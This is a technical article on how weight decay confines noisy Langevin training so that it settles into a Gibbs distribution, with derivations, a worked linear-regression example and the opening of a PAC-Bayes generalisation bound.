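# Weight decay as a confining potential: the Gibbs distribution of noisy training and the generalisation of neural networks

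## What are weight decay, Langevin dynamics and a Gibbs distribution?

Weight decay shrinks every weight in a neural network by a tiny fraction at each training step, in addition to the usual adjustment that reduces the network's errors. The technique is decades old and widely used, from image classifiers to large language models, but D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) write in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that its role in deep networks is still poorly understood.

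One body of theory models training as a descent down a landscape with random jolts. In this model, weight decay is the force that keeps the weights from drifting off without limit, which lets the process settle into the Gibbs distribution, which comes from statistical physics.

### Training loss, test error and the gap between them

A neural network computes a function that depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Write $\theta$ for the whole list and $d$ for its length. Training uses $N$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$, such as images with their correct labels, and a loss $\ell(\theta, z)$ that measures how badly the network does on example $z$. The training loss is the average

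$$L_S(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta, z_i).$$

A low training loss is only a means to a low test error, which is the expected error on a fresh example from the same source. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) set out to bound this gap in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*. They distinguish the loss from the error because an algorithm usually minimises something smooth, such as the logistic loss, while its users care about the share of wrong answers. A network with a small gap can still be bad: one that guesses at random between two classes is wrong half the time on both training and fresh examples, so its gap is zero.

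The gap is a puzzle because modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have so many weights that they could fit the training set in many ways, some of which fail on new data. In *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026) train a network of 400,000 weights on only 2,000 images of handwritten digits, or 200 weights per image, first with the true labels and then with random ones. Training can reach a low error on either kind of label. With random labels there is nothing to learn, so the error on new images stays at one half however low the training error is. Neither the size of the network nor its training error can therefore explain why it does well on real data, so theorists look to the training procedure, including weight decay, for some of the explanation.

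### Weight decay as a penalty on large weights

The gradient $\nabla L_S(\theta)$ is the direction in weight space in which the training loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes small steps the other way, with a step size $\eta$ called the learning rate. Weight decay adds a shrinking factor:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\gamma)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_S(\theta_t).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight-decay coefficient. D'Angelo and colleagues train one of their image classifiers with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, so weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.05% per step. A weight that the loss did not affect would halve in about 1,400 steps.

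The same step comes out of a different recipe. Add to the training loss a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, known as an L2 penalty:

$$L_S(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The gradient of the penalty is $\gamma\theta$, so an ordinary gradient step on this sum is $\theta_t - \eta\nabla L_S(\theta_t) - \eta\gamma\theta_t$. Collecting the two terms in $\theta_t$ gives the weight-decay step exactly. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove this for gradient descent on random batches of data too. They point out that if the shrinkage per step is what matters, the right penalty coefficient changes whenever the learning rate does. The equivalence holds only for plain gradient descent, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) also notes, and fails for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately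 for each weight.

If the training loss is the height of a landscape, the penalty adds a wide bowl whose sides slope down towards the origin. Physicists call such a term a confining potential. When a network trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, can separate the data perfectly, the loss approaches its minimum only as the weights go to infinity. D'Angelo and colleagues note that without weight decay the weights then grow without bound.

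### Two kinds of noise

Computing $\nabla L_S$ exactly takes a pass through all $N$ examples. In practice the algorithm picks a random minibatch of $B$ examples at each step and averages their gradients into an estimate $g_t$. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(g_t + \gamma\theta_t).$$

The estimate is correct on average but has a random error each time, so every step equals a full-gradient step plus noise. Averaging over $B$ independent examples divides the variance of the noise by $B$, so larger batches give less noise. The noise is strong in directions where the gradients of individual examples differ and weak or absent in others, and this pattern changes as the weights move.

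Langevin dynamics replaces this awkward noise with a simpler kind. It takes its name from the physicist Paul Langevin, who in 1908 described the jittery motion of a particle in a fluid. The weights move in continuous time, downhill on the penalised loss, while Gaussian noise of equal strength pushes them in all directions:

$$d\theta_t = -\nabla L_S(\theta_t)\,dt - \gamma\,\theta_t\,dt + \sqrt{2/\beta}\;dw_t.$$

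The symbol $w_t$ stands for Brownian motion. Over a short time $\Delta t$, each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with variance $2\Delta t/\beta$. The noise weakens as the inverse temperature $\beta$ grows, so the motion is almost plain gradient descent at large $\beta$ and mostly noise at small $\beta$.

A computer can't run continuous time. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, cuts it into steps of length $\eta$ and uses minibatch gradients:

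$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,(g_k + \gamma\theta_k) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi_k,$$

where $\xi_k$ is a fresh vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. This is the update that Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, analyse, except that they leave any penalty inside the loss. To get a feel for the sizes, take $\eta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$. Each weight then moves at random by about 0.0045 per step, which sounds negligible. In a network of 400,000 weights, though, these nudges add up to a displacement of length 2.8, so "little noise" is a relative term.

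SGLD contains both kinds of noise, and which one dominates depends on the step size. The deliberately added noise has variance $2\eta/\beta$ per step, while the minibatch noise has variance proportional to $\eta^2/B$. Halving the step size therefore halves the variance of the added noise but quarters that of the minibatch noise, so with small enough steps the minibatch noise becomes negligible and SGLD behaves like Langevin dynamics. Ordinary SGD has no added noise, which makes results about Langevin dynamics harder to extend to it.

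### The Gibbs distribution and the role of β

A process with constant noise never comes to rest at one point. What can come to rest is the distribution over weights, that is, the probability of finding the process in each region of weight space. A distribution that the process leaves unchanged once reached is a stationary distribution, and for Langevin dynamics with weight decay it has the density

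$$p_\infty(\theta) \;\propto\; e^{-\beta L_S(\theta)}\; e^{-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2}, \qquad \lambda = \beta\gamma.$$

This is a Gibbs distribution. The factor $e^{-\beta L_S}$ makes weights with a low training loss exponentially more likely. The other factor, which comes from weight decay, is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight.

To see the effect of $\beta$, suppose there are only two possible solutions, A with training loss 0.10 and B with training loss 0.11. If both weight vectors have the same length, the Gaussian factor cancels, and A is $e^{0.01\beta}$ times as likely as B.

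| Inverse temperature | Odds of A against B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 100$ | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 27% |
| $\beta = 1{,}000$ | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

A loss difference of 0.01 gives the lower-loss state only a mild advantage at $\beta = 100$, but makes it almost certain at $\beta = 1{,}000$. The weight space of a real network is continuous, so a region's probability also depends on its volume, and a broad region with a slightly higher loss can be more probable than a narrow one with a lower loss.

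Generalisation theory needs a way to say how far such a distribution is from another one, and it mostly uses the KL divergence, or relative entropy. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over a set of outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the outcomes are continuous. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat. In the example, let $q$ be an even split between A and B, which is the Gibbs distribution at $\beta = 0$, before the training data have had any influence. The divergence of the Gibbs distribution from $q$ is 0.11 nats at $\beta = 100$ and 0.69 nats at $\beta = 1{,}000$. It can't go much higher, because choosing one of two equally likely options costs at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The order of the arguments matters: at $\beta = 1{,}000$ the divergence of the even split from the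 Gibbs distribution is 4.3 nats. The KL divergence enters the theory because certain guarantees, known as PAC-Bayes bounds, limit the test error in terms of the training error and the divergence of the learned distribution from one fixed before seeing the data. The more the training data have moved the distribution, the weaker the guarantee.

The natural reference point for a Gibbs distribution is the Gaussian factor. Statisticians would call this factor a prior, because it describes which weights are plausible before seeing the data. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, already interpreted their penalty on network complexity as an assumption about the prior distribution of the weights.

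### Where the ideas came from

Weight decay and Langevin noise developed in separate fields. Hanson and Pratt discussed decaying weights in 1988 and described earlier work of the kind as resting on ad hoc arguments. *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (Krogh and Hertz, 1991) is probably the first careful explanation of why weight decay helps. Krogh and Hertz credited the observation that it helps to a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. They solved the case of a linear network. With fewer examples than weights, there is a valley of weight vectors with zero training error, and the examples contain no information for choosing among them. Even a very small weight decay shrinks the part of the weights that the examples don't determine, leaving the shortest vector in the valley, which is the best choice on average. If the labels contain random errors, a decay of the right size also keeps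 the network from fitting some of them. Krogh and Hertz found that the right size is the variance of the label errors divided by the mean square of the true weights.

For networks with hidden layers, they had only a local approximation and an appeal to Ockham's razor, so they tested weight decay on NetTalk, a task of pronouncing English words. They used a network with about 8,400 weights and trained it on between 400 and 5,000 words. On 1,000 other words, weight decay clearly reduced the squared error, but it reduced the share of wrong phonemes by less.

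The idea of adding noise to gradient descent came from optimisation. Gelfand and Mitter, in *Simulated Annealing Type Algorithms for Multivariate Optimization* (1991), wanted to find the lowest point of a function with many valleys, where plain gradient descent gets stuck in whichever valley it enters. They added Gaussian noise to the descent and reduced it very slowly. At a fixed temperature the underlying process has a Gibbs distribution, which concentrates on the lowest points as the temperature falls, and they proved that the step-by-step algorithm converges to those points too. Their proof needed the process to stay inside a ball. They remarked that some such restraint seemed necessary in practice as well, because the iterates occasionally grew large enough to cause numerical problems, even with a function that rises steeply far out. The quadratic penalty of weight decay serves a similar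 purpose but restrains the weights more softly.

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, introduced minibatches and named the method SGLD. They wanted to sample from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights given a prior and the data, without using the whole dataset at every step. In the notation used here, their algorithm has $\beta = N$, the negative log-likelihood as the loss, and a step size that shrinks towards zero. The minibatch noise dominates at first and the algorithm works as an optimiser, but the added noise later takes over and it becomes a sampler, with no change to the update rule.

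### Two open questions

In the Gibbs picture, weight decay shapes the distribution through a Gaussian factor, but its practical effect may be small. Harel and colleagues point out that the coefficient $\gamma = \lambda/\beta$ can be tiny when the noise is weak, and in their experiments it did not seem to have a significant effect at practical timescales. They also warn that, although noise narrows the generalisation gap in their theory, it may not lower the test error, because it can also raise the training error.

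It is harder to tell whether real networks behave this way. Most train with minibatch noise alone and for a limited time, and nobody trains them until they reach a stationary distribution. D'Angelo and colleagues conclude from experiments on image classifiers and language models that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser (a direct restraint on what the network can fit), and that it helps by changing the course of training.

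## What distribution does noisy training with weight decay settle into?

Let $U(\theta) = L_S(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ be the penalised loss, so that the Gibbs density is proportional to $e^{-\beta U(\theta)}$. Deriving this density from Langevin dynamics shows which conditions the result depends on. The standard loss for classifiers fails one of them unless weight decay or something similar is present.

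### Setting the probability flux to zero

If we repeat the same training run a very large number of times, each with its own noise, the density $p(\theta, t)$ describes how concentrated the runs are around $\theta$ at time $t$. In a short time $h$, gradient descent moves each run by $-h\nabla U$, and the noise adds a Gaussian amount with variance $2h/\beta$ to each weight.

The derivation in *Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on the theory of neural networks, turns this rule for single copies into an equation for the density. The density at time $t+h$ is a sum over all the places a copy could have come from, each multiplied by the probability of the jump. Expanding that sum to first order in $h$ leaves only two terms, one from the mean of the jump and one from its variance. For a single weight $w$ the result is

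$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial J}{\partial w}, \qquad J = -U'(w)\,p - \frac{1}{\beta}\frac{\partial p}{\partial w}.$$

This is the Fokker–Planck equation. The flux $J$ is the net probability crossing the point $w$ per unit time. Its first term, drift, carries probability toward lower $U$, and its second, diffusion, carries it from regions of high density to regions of low density. With $d$ weights the flux becomes a vector, $J = -p\,\nabla U - \frac{1}{\beta}\nabla p$, and the density changes wherever inflow and outflow differ.

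A stationary density doesn't change, so for a single weight $J$ must be the same at every point. No probability streams in from infinity, so that constant is zero, and drift and diffusion cancel everywhere:

$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} = -\beta\,\nabla U \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln p = -\beta U + \text{const} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_\infty(\theta) \propto e^{-\beta L_S(\theta)}\,e^{-\frac{\beta\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2}.$$

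The inverse temperature multiplies the whole objective, including the penalty, so $\lambda = \beta\gamma$. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero while noise spreads them out, just as gravity pulls air molecules down while random motion spreads them out, making the density of air fall off exponentially with height.

With many weights, probability could in principle circulate in closed loops, keeping the density constant while the flux is not zero. In Langevin dynamics, the drift is the gradient of a single function and the noise is equally strong in all directions, so the zero-flux density still solves the equation. Harel and colleagues note that it is the only stationary distribution, which rules out such circulation in the stationary state.

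The distribution depends strongly on the form of the noise. Harel and colleagues also solve the case where the noise variance is proportional to $L_S + \alpha$, with $\alpha$ a small positive constant and the weights confined to a box. The same zero-flux calculation gives a density proportional to $(L_S + \alpha)^{-(\beta+1)}$, a power of the loss instead of an exponential. For solutions A and B, with losses 0.10 and 0.11, constant noise at $\beta = 100$ made A 2.7 times as likely as B. Loss-dependent noise with the same $\beta$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ makes A about 6,600 times as likely as B, because the noise is weaker where the loss is low.

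### Why the loss alone may have no stationary distribution

A probability density has to integrate to one, so $e^{-\beta U}$ needs a finite integral over the whole weight space. Without weight decay, this integral is infinite for common losses.

Take one weight $w$ and one training example that the model classifies correctly when $w$ is positive. The logistic loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-w})$, and without decay the candidate density is

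$$e^{-\beta \ln(1+e^{-w})} = (1 + e^{-w})^{-\beta}.$$

This tends to 1 as $w$ grows. At $\beta = 1{,}000$ it is 0.001 at $w = 5$, 0.96 at $w = 10$ and 0.9997 at $w = 15$. Because it stays near 1 from there on, the area under the curve is infinite, and no constant can scale that area to one.

The process itself never settles either. Beyond $w = 10$ the loss is so flat that the weight moves almost entirely at random, and its typical distance from the origin grows like $\sqrt{2t/\beta}$, reaching about 45 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Gradient descent without noise would also drift outwards, but only like $\ln t$, and would have reached about 14 by then. Adding noise to an unconfined classifier therefore makes its weights grow faster.

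Squared error has the same problem whenever there are fewer examples than weights. The valley of zero-error solutions that Krogh and Hertz studied extends to infinity, and the density is constant along it.

Weight decay cures both cases with a one-line argument. If the loss is never negative, then $e^{-\beta L_S}$ is at most 1, and so

$$Z = \int e^{-\beta L_S(\theta)}\, e^{-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2}\,d\theta \;\le\; \int e^{-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2}\,d\theta = \left(\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\right)^{d/2} < \infty.$$

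The argument does not require the loss to be convex or to grow at infinity. In the one-weight example, the density has no peak without weight decay, but with $\gamma = 0.001$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$ it peaks at about $w = 5.2$ with a spread of roughly 0.4.

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, point out that a vanishing flux is not quite enough. The flux calculation is local, so it doesn't rule out that some copies of the process run off to infinity in finite time, which would drain probability out of the system. They prove that this doesn't happen with weight decay, provided the loss is non-negative and its gradient doesn't change too abruptly. They drafted the proof with the help of the language model Claude and checked it themselves. The only global fact the proof uses is that the $Z$ above is finite, so the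 same inequality that makes the density normalisable also keeps the process from escaping.

The theorems don't cover networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. The gradients of these networks jump, which violates the smoothness condition. Harel and colleagues assume a twice differentiable loss in their theory but use ReLU networks in their experiments. The jumps in the gradient probably don't change the stationary distribution much.

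### Other ways to confine the weights

Weight decay is one of several ways to confine the weights. Harel and colleagues also analyse a process confined to a box, where each weight has a lower and an upper limit and the process reflects at the boundary. No probability crosses the boundary, so the zero-flux solution still holds inside, and the stationary density is proportional to $e^{-\beta L_S}$ within the box and zero outside. A uniform factor thus replaces the Gaussian factor from weight decay. The practical counterpart is clipping weights to a fixed range.

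Leimkuhler, Vlaar and colleagues (2021), in *Better Training using Weight-Constrained Stochastic Dynamics*, keep the weights exactly on a chosen surface during noisy training. One constraint enforces $|\theta_i| \le r$ by pairing each weight with a dummy variable $\xi_i$ and requiring $\theta_i^2 + \xi_i^2 = r^2$, so that the pair moves on a circle. Others limit the length of the vector of weights entering a unit, or keep weight matrices orthogonal. The stationary distribution is again a Gibbs distribution, but on the chosen surface.

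The distribution depends on which constraint is used, even when two constraints have the same limits. A point distributed uniformly around a circle is more often near the left and right extremes than near the middle, so the circle constraint amounts to a prior proportional to $1/\sqrt{r^2 - \theta_i^2}$, which favours weights close to $\pm r$. A reflecting box with the same limits gives a uniform prior, and weight decay favours small weights.

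Leimkuhler and colleagues describe weight decay as the soft version of their magnitude constraint. They compared the two on a toy problem, separating two spirals with one hidden layer of 500 units. Plain SGD reached 81% test accuracy and the circle constraint with added noise reached 91.7%; the constrained methods stayed ahead over 100 runs. Weight decay with $\gamma = 0.0001$ steadied the test loss but didn't raise the accuracy. The comparison used a single decay setting on a two-dimensional problem, so it is weak evidence about how the two methods compare in general.

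A loss that rises steeply far from the origin confines the weights by itself. Raginsky and colleagues assume dissipativity, which means that far from the origin the gradient pulls the weights back at least in proportion to their distance from it. They mention weight decay as a way to guarantee this condition.

### Two conventions for the strength of the decay

Since $\lambda = \beta\gamma$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ cannot both stay fixed when the noise changes. A practitioner would keep the decay coefficient $\gamma$ fixed while $\beta$ varies. Keeping $\lambda$ fixed instead keeps the prior fixed, but makes the decay coefficient $\gamma = \lambda/\beta$ depend on the noise. Papers use both conventions, often with the letter $\lambda$ for either quantity.

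| Inverse temperature | $\gamma$ fixed at 0.0001: spread of the Gaussian factor | $\lambda$ fixed at 5: decay coefficient | $\lambda$ fixed at 5: spread of the Gaussian factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1{,}000$ | 3.16 | 0.005 | 0.45 |
| $\beta = 50{,}000$ | 0.45 | 0.0001 | 0.45 |
| $\beta = 1{,}000{,}000$ | 0.10 | 0.000005 | 0.45 |

The two conventions give different limits as the noise vanishes. With $\gamma$ fixed, the distribution collapses onto the minimum of the penalised loss, so weight decay still biases the solution in the limit. With $\lambda$ fixed, the decay vanishes with the noise and the distribution collapses onto the minima of the training loss alone. The Gaussian factor then only determines which of those minima are more likely. In Krogh and Hertz's valley, the first limit is a single point, close to the zero-error solution with the smallest norm if $\gamma$ is small.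 The second is a Gaussian distribution along the valley, whose variance stays at $1/\lambda$ in every free direction.

Raginsky et al. multiply the whole objective by $\beta$, so any penalty inside it follows the fixed-$\gamma$ convention. Harel et al. and Tsipory et al. write the decay term as $\lambda\theta/\beta$ so that the Gaussian factor matches the distribution from which training starts. Tsipory et al. give each layer its own $\lambda$ for the same reason. Harel et al. switch to the fixed-$\gamma$ convention when they tabulate their bound against earlier ones but keep the same symbol, so a formula carried from one part of their paper to the other will be wrong by a factor of $\beta$.

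The convention also bears on whether the decay in these theories is realistic. With the usual initialisation, the variance of a starting weight is about one over the width of its layer, so matching the prior to it makes $\lambda$ roughly equal to the width. Harel and colleagues call the resulting $\gamma$ small, but it is an ordinary value. For a layer of 256 units, as in their networks for handwritten digits, and $\beta = 60{,}000$, one unit for each image in the standard training set, $\gamma$ is about 0.004. D'Angelo and colleagues used 0.005 for one of their image classifiers. The decay is hard to notice because it is slow. At a learning rate of 0.01, a weight that does not affect the loss would take about 23,000 steps to shrink by a factor of 2.7.

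### Where the mass lies

Along a direction where the training loss doesn't change, the Gibbs distribution is just the Gaussian factor. With $\beta = 50{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.0001$, $\lambda$ is 5 and each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.45. A million such weights have a typical norm of $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000/5} \approx 447$.

Although the density is highest at the origin, almost all of the mass lies in a thin shell far from it. The squared norm of the free weights is a sum of a million independent terms, so it varies little relative to its size, and the norm is 447 give or take about 0.3. A million weights initialised at a scale of 0.03 have a norm of about 30. At this combination of noise and decay, training that reached the Gibbs distribution would therefore increase the norm of the free weights about fifteenfold.

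The loss matters for the norm too, and an exact identity relates the two. Under the Gibbs density, $\nabla p_\infty = -\beta\, p_\infty \nabla U$. Multiplying by $\theta$ and integrating by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta\cdot\nabla U] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\int \theta\cdot\nabla p_\infty\,d\theta = \frac{1}{\beta}\int (\nabla\cdot\theta)\,p_\infty\,d\theta = \frac{d}{\beta},$$

since $\nabla\cdot\theta = d$ and the boundary terms vanish. Splitting $\nabla U$ into its two parts yields

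$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta\|^2 = \frac{d}{\beta} - \mathbb{E}[\theta\cdot\nabla L_S].$$

The noise pushes the weights outwards at a rate set by $d/\beta$, and the decay and the loss gradient together must balance it with an equal inward pull. If the loss exerts no net radial force, $\mathbb{E}\|\theta\|^2$ is $d/\lambda$, the prior value. If the loss pulls the weights inwards on average, the norm is smaller. If it pushes them outwards, as the logistic loss does on correctly classified data, the norm exceeds the prior value. The identity is exact for any loss smooth enough for the integration by parts.

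The identity also explains a bound of Raginsky and colleagues. Their dissipativity condition is $\theta\cdot\nabla U \ge m\|\theta\|^2 - b$ for positive $m$ and non-negative $b$. Substituting this into the identity gives $\mathbb{E}\|\theta\|^2 \le (b + d/\beta)/m$ at stationarity. Their own result is stronger because it bounds the mean squared norm throughout training, by this level plus a constant that depends on the starting point.

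### Flat basins against deep ones

A deep network's loss has many minima, and the Gibbs distribution divides its mass among them. Suppose $\hat\theta$ is a minimum of the penalised loss, and let $H$ be the Hessian of $L_S$ there, the matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Close to the minimum,

$$U(\theta) \approx U(\hat\theta) + \tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top (H + \gamma I)(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

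The integral of $e^{-\beta U}$ over the basin is then a Gaussian integral, and this is the Laplace approximation:

$$\text{mass of basin} \;\propto\; e^{-\beta U(\hat\theta)}\,\det(H+\gamma I)^{-1/2}.$$

The exponential gives more probability to deeper basins, and the determinant gives more to flatter ones, because a basin with low curvature has more volume. Weight decay affects both factors, because $U(\hat\theta)$ includes the penalty on the length of $\hat\theta$ and $\gamma$ adds to every curvature.

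The second effect limits how much a basin can gain from being flat. Suppose a sharp basin has curvature 1 in some direction and a flatter basin has curvature $h$. That direction raises the flatter basin's probability relative to the sharp one's by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\gamma)/(h+\gamma)}$. The last column below assumes that the basins differ in 100 such directions, and gives how much lower the sharp basin's penalised loss would have to be for the two to be equally probable at $\beta = 50{,}000$.

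| Curvature of the flat basin | Gain per direction, no decay | Gain per direction, $\gamma = 0.0001$ | Break-even loss difference with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.95 | 0.0046 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 71 | 0.0085 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 99.5 | 0.0092 |
| 0 | infinite | 100 | 0.0092 |

Without decay, a perfectly flat direction has infinite volume, which outweighs any difference in loss. Weight decay limits this volume advantage to at most $\sqrt{(1+\gamma)/\gamma}$, which is about 100 here and would be about 10 if $\gamma$ were 0.01. Stronger decay makes the distribution depend less on differences in flatness among basins whose curvature is already below $\gamma$.

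The approximation requires the loss to stay roughly quadratic over the width of the basin, which is $1/\sqrt{\beta(h+\gamma)}$ in a direction of curvature $h$. This is plausible in steep directions, but in the flattest ones the width is again 0.45, and there is little reason to expect a network's loss to stay quadratic over that distance. The table therefore illustrates how the trade-off works but can't be used to compute the odds between two trained networks.

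Within a basin, the same approximation shows how much the noise raises the loss. Each direction adds $1/(2\beta)$ to the average penalised loss, whatever its curvature, so the total is $d/(2\beta)$. For a million weights at $\beta = 50{,}000$ that comes to 10, far above the loss a classifier should have, but much of this increase can fall on the penalty instead of the training loss. A direction of curvature $h$ adds $\frac{1}{2\beta}\cdot\frac{h}{h+\gamma}$ to the training loss and the rest to the penalty, so flat directions barely raise the training loss. The increase in training loss therefore depends mainly on how many directions have a curvature well above $\gamma$. With 10,000 such directions it is about 0.1, and if all million were that steep it would be about 10.

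Raginsky and colleagues prove a rigorous version for general losses, in which the excess of the penalised loss is at most of order $(d/\beta)\log((\beta+1)/d)$. Tsipory and colleagues object that such a bound is vacuous once the number of weights exceeds $\beta$, as it does in most modern networks. They are right about the bound, which is derived as if every direction were steep, but this doesn't mean that the Gibbs distribution itself fits the data badly in such networks.

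### A case with exact answers: linear regression

When the loss is quadratic, it has only one basin and the Laplace approximation is exact. Harel and colleagues work out such a case in full. Each input $x$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, and its label is $y = x^\top\theta^* + \varepsilon$, where the true weights $\theta^*$ have length 1 and the label noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The training loss is half the mean squared error. The rows of the matrix $X$ are the $N$ inputs, $\mathbf{y}$ is the vector of labels, and $A = X^\top X/N$ is the Hessian of the loss. With more examples than weights, the least-squares solution $\theta_{\mathrm{LS}}$ is unique.

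The stationary distribution is a Gaussian with

$$\text{mean } \bar\theta = (A+\gamma I)^{-1}A\,\theta_{\mathrm{LS}} = \frac{1}{N}(A+\gamma I)^{-1}X^\top \mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{covariance } \Sigma = \frac{1}{\beta}(A+\gamma I)^{-1}.$$

The mean of this distribution is exactly the ridge regression solution, which is what training with weight decay and no noise would give. The noise spreads the weights around that mean.

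In an example with $d = 100$, $N = 10{,}000$, $\beta = 1{,}000$, $\lambda = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $\gamma$ is 0.1. With a hundred training examples per weight, $A$ is close to the identity matrix. The mean is then about $\theta_{\mathrm{LS}}/1.1$, a shrinkage of 9%, and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.030 around it. This is about a third of the standard deviation under the Gaussian factor alone, which is 0.1. The expected squared norm is 0.92, with 0.83 from the mean and 0.09 from the noise. These values satisfy the second-moment identity, since $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\|\theta\|^2$ is 0.092 and $d/\beta$ minus the average of $\theta\cdot\nabla L_S$ is $0.100 - 0.008 = 0.092$.

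Averaged over the label noise, the expected training loss is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big(1-\frac{d}{N}\Big) + \frac{1}{2\beta}\mathrm{Tr}\big[A(A+\gamma I)^{-1}\big] + \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\theta^{*\top}A(A+\gamma I)^{-2}\theta^* + \frac{\sigma^2\gamma^2}{2N}\mathrm{Tr}\big[(A+\gamma I)^{-2}\big].$$

In order, these terms are what least squares can't fit (0.124), the cost of the Langevin noise (0.045), the cost of shrinking the true weights (0.004), and a correction of about 0.00001. They add up to 0.173. The population loss, meaning the expected loss on a fresh example, is

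$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{2\beta}\mathrm{Tr}\big[(A+\gamma I)^{-1}\big] + \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\big\|(A+\gamma I)^{-1}\theta^*\big\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2N}\mathrm{Tr}\big[A(A+\gamma I)^{-2}\big].$$

This comes to 0.176, of which 0.125 is from unpredictable label noise, 0.046 from the Langevin noise, 0.004 from shrinkage, and 0.001 from estimating the weights on a finite sample.

Less noise changes the picture as follows, with $\lambda$ held at 100.

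| Inverse temperature | Decay coefficient | Training loss | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1{,}000$ | 0.1 | 0.1733 | 0.1761 |
| $\beta = 10{,}000$ | 0.01 | 0.1287 | 0.1313 |
| $\beta = 40{,}000$ | 0.0025 | 0.1250 | 0.1275 |
| no noise, no decay | 0 | 0.1238 | 0.1263 |

Harel and colleagues use the example to argue that training can tolerate noise. When $\beta$ is much larger than $d$ and much smaller than $N$, their bound on the generalisation gap is small and noise increases both losses only slightly. The numbers above meet that condition only loosely, with a factor of ten on each side, and the population loss at $\beta = 1{,}000$ is 39% above the noise-free value. Getting the increase down to 5% takes a $\beta$ of about 8,000, which is nearly $N$. Keeping both the bound and the increase in loss small is possible, but it takes far more than a hundred examples per weight.

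The noise also does not reduce the gap between the two losses in this example, which is 0.0025 without noise and 0.0028 at $\beta = 1{,}000$. Least squares with this much data would not overfit even without noise, so the noise only raises both losses by about the same amount.

The row for $\beta = 40{,}000$ is special because the Bayesian assumptions behind the Gibbs distribution are correct there. *Lecture notes* shows that with squared error the distribution is a Bayesian posterior, in which the temperature sets the assumed variance of the label noise. For a loss averaged over $N$ examples, that variance is $N/\beta$. It is 10 at $\beta = 1{,}000$, forty times the true value of 0.25, and equals the true value at $\beta = 40{,}000$. The prior is also correct, since $1/\lambda = 0.01$ is the mean square of the true weights. The resulting decay coefficient, 0.0025, is the optimum that Krogh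 and Hertz found, once their figure of 25 is divided by $N$ to suit an averaged loss.

Even then, a single draw from the posterior does slightly worse than plain least squares, 0.1275 against 0.1263, while the posterior mean would do very slightly better. Uncertainty in the estimate and the randomness of the draw both add to a draw's error, and in this matched case they add equal amounts.

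## What does a draw from the Gibbs distribution guarantee about test error?

The population loss can be computed exactly in the regression example only because the true weights are given. Someone who trains a network on real data doesn't know them and needs a bound on the test error that can be computed from the training set alone. PAC-Bayes gives such bounds for learning rules that end in a random draw, as Langevin dynamics does, and weight decay determines the prior in these bounds.

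### The bound and its terms

Let $\pi$ be the Gaussian factor from weight decay, and let $q$ be any distribution over weights. Suppose the error on one example lies between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Write $E_S(q)$ for the average training error of networks drawn from $q$, and $E_D(q)$ for their average test error. Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, use a form that Andreas Maurer proved in 2004. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set, every $q$ satisfies

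$$\mathrm{kl}\big(E_S(q)\,\|\,E_D(q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{N}.$$

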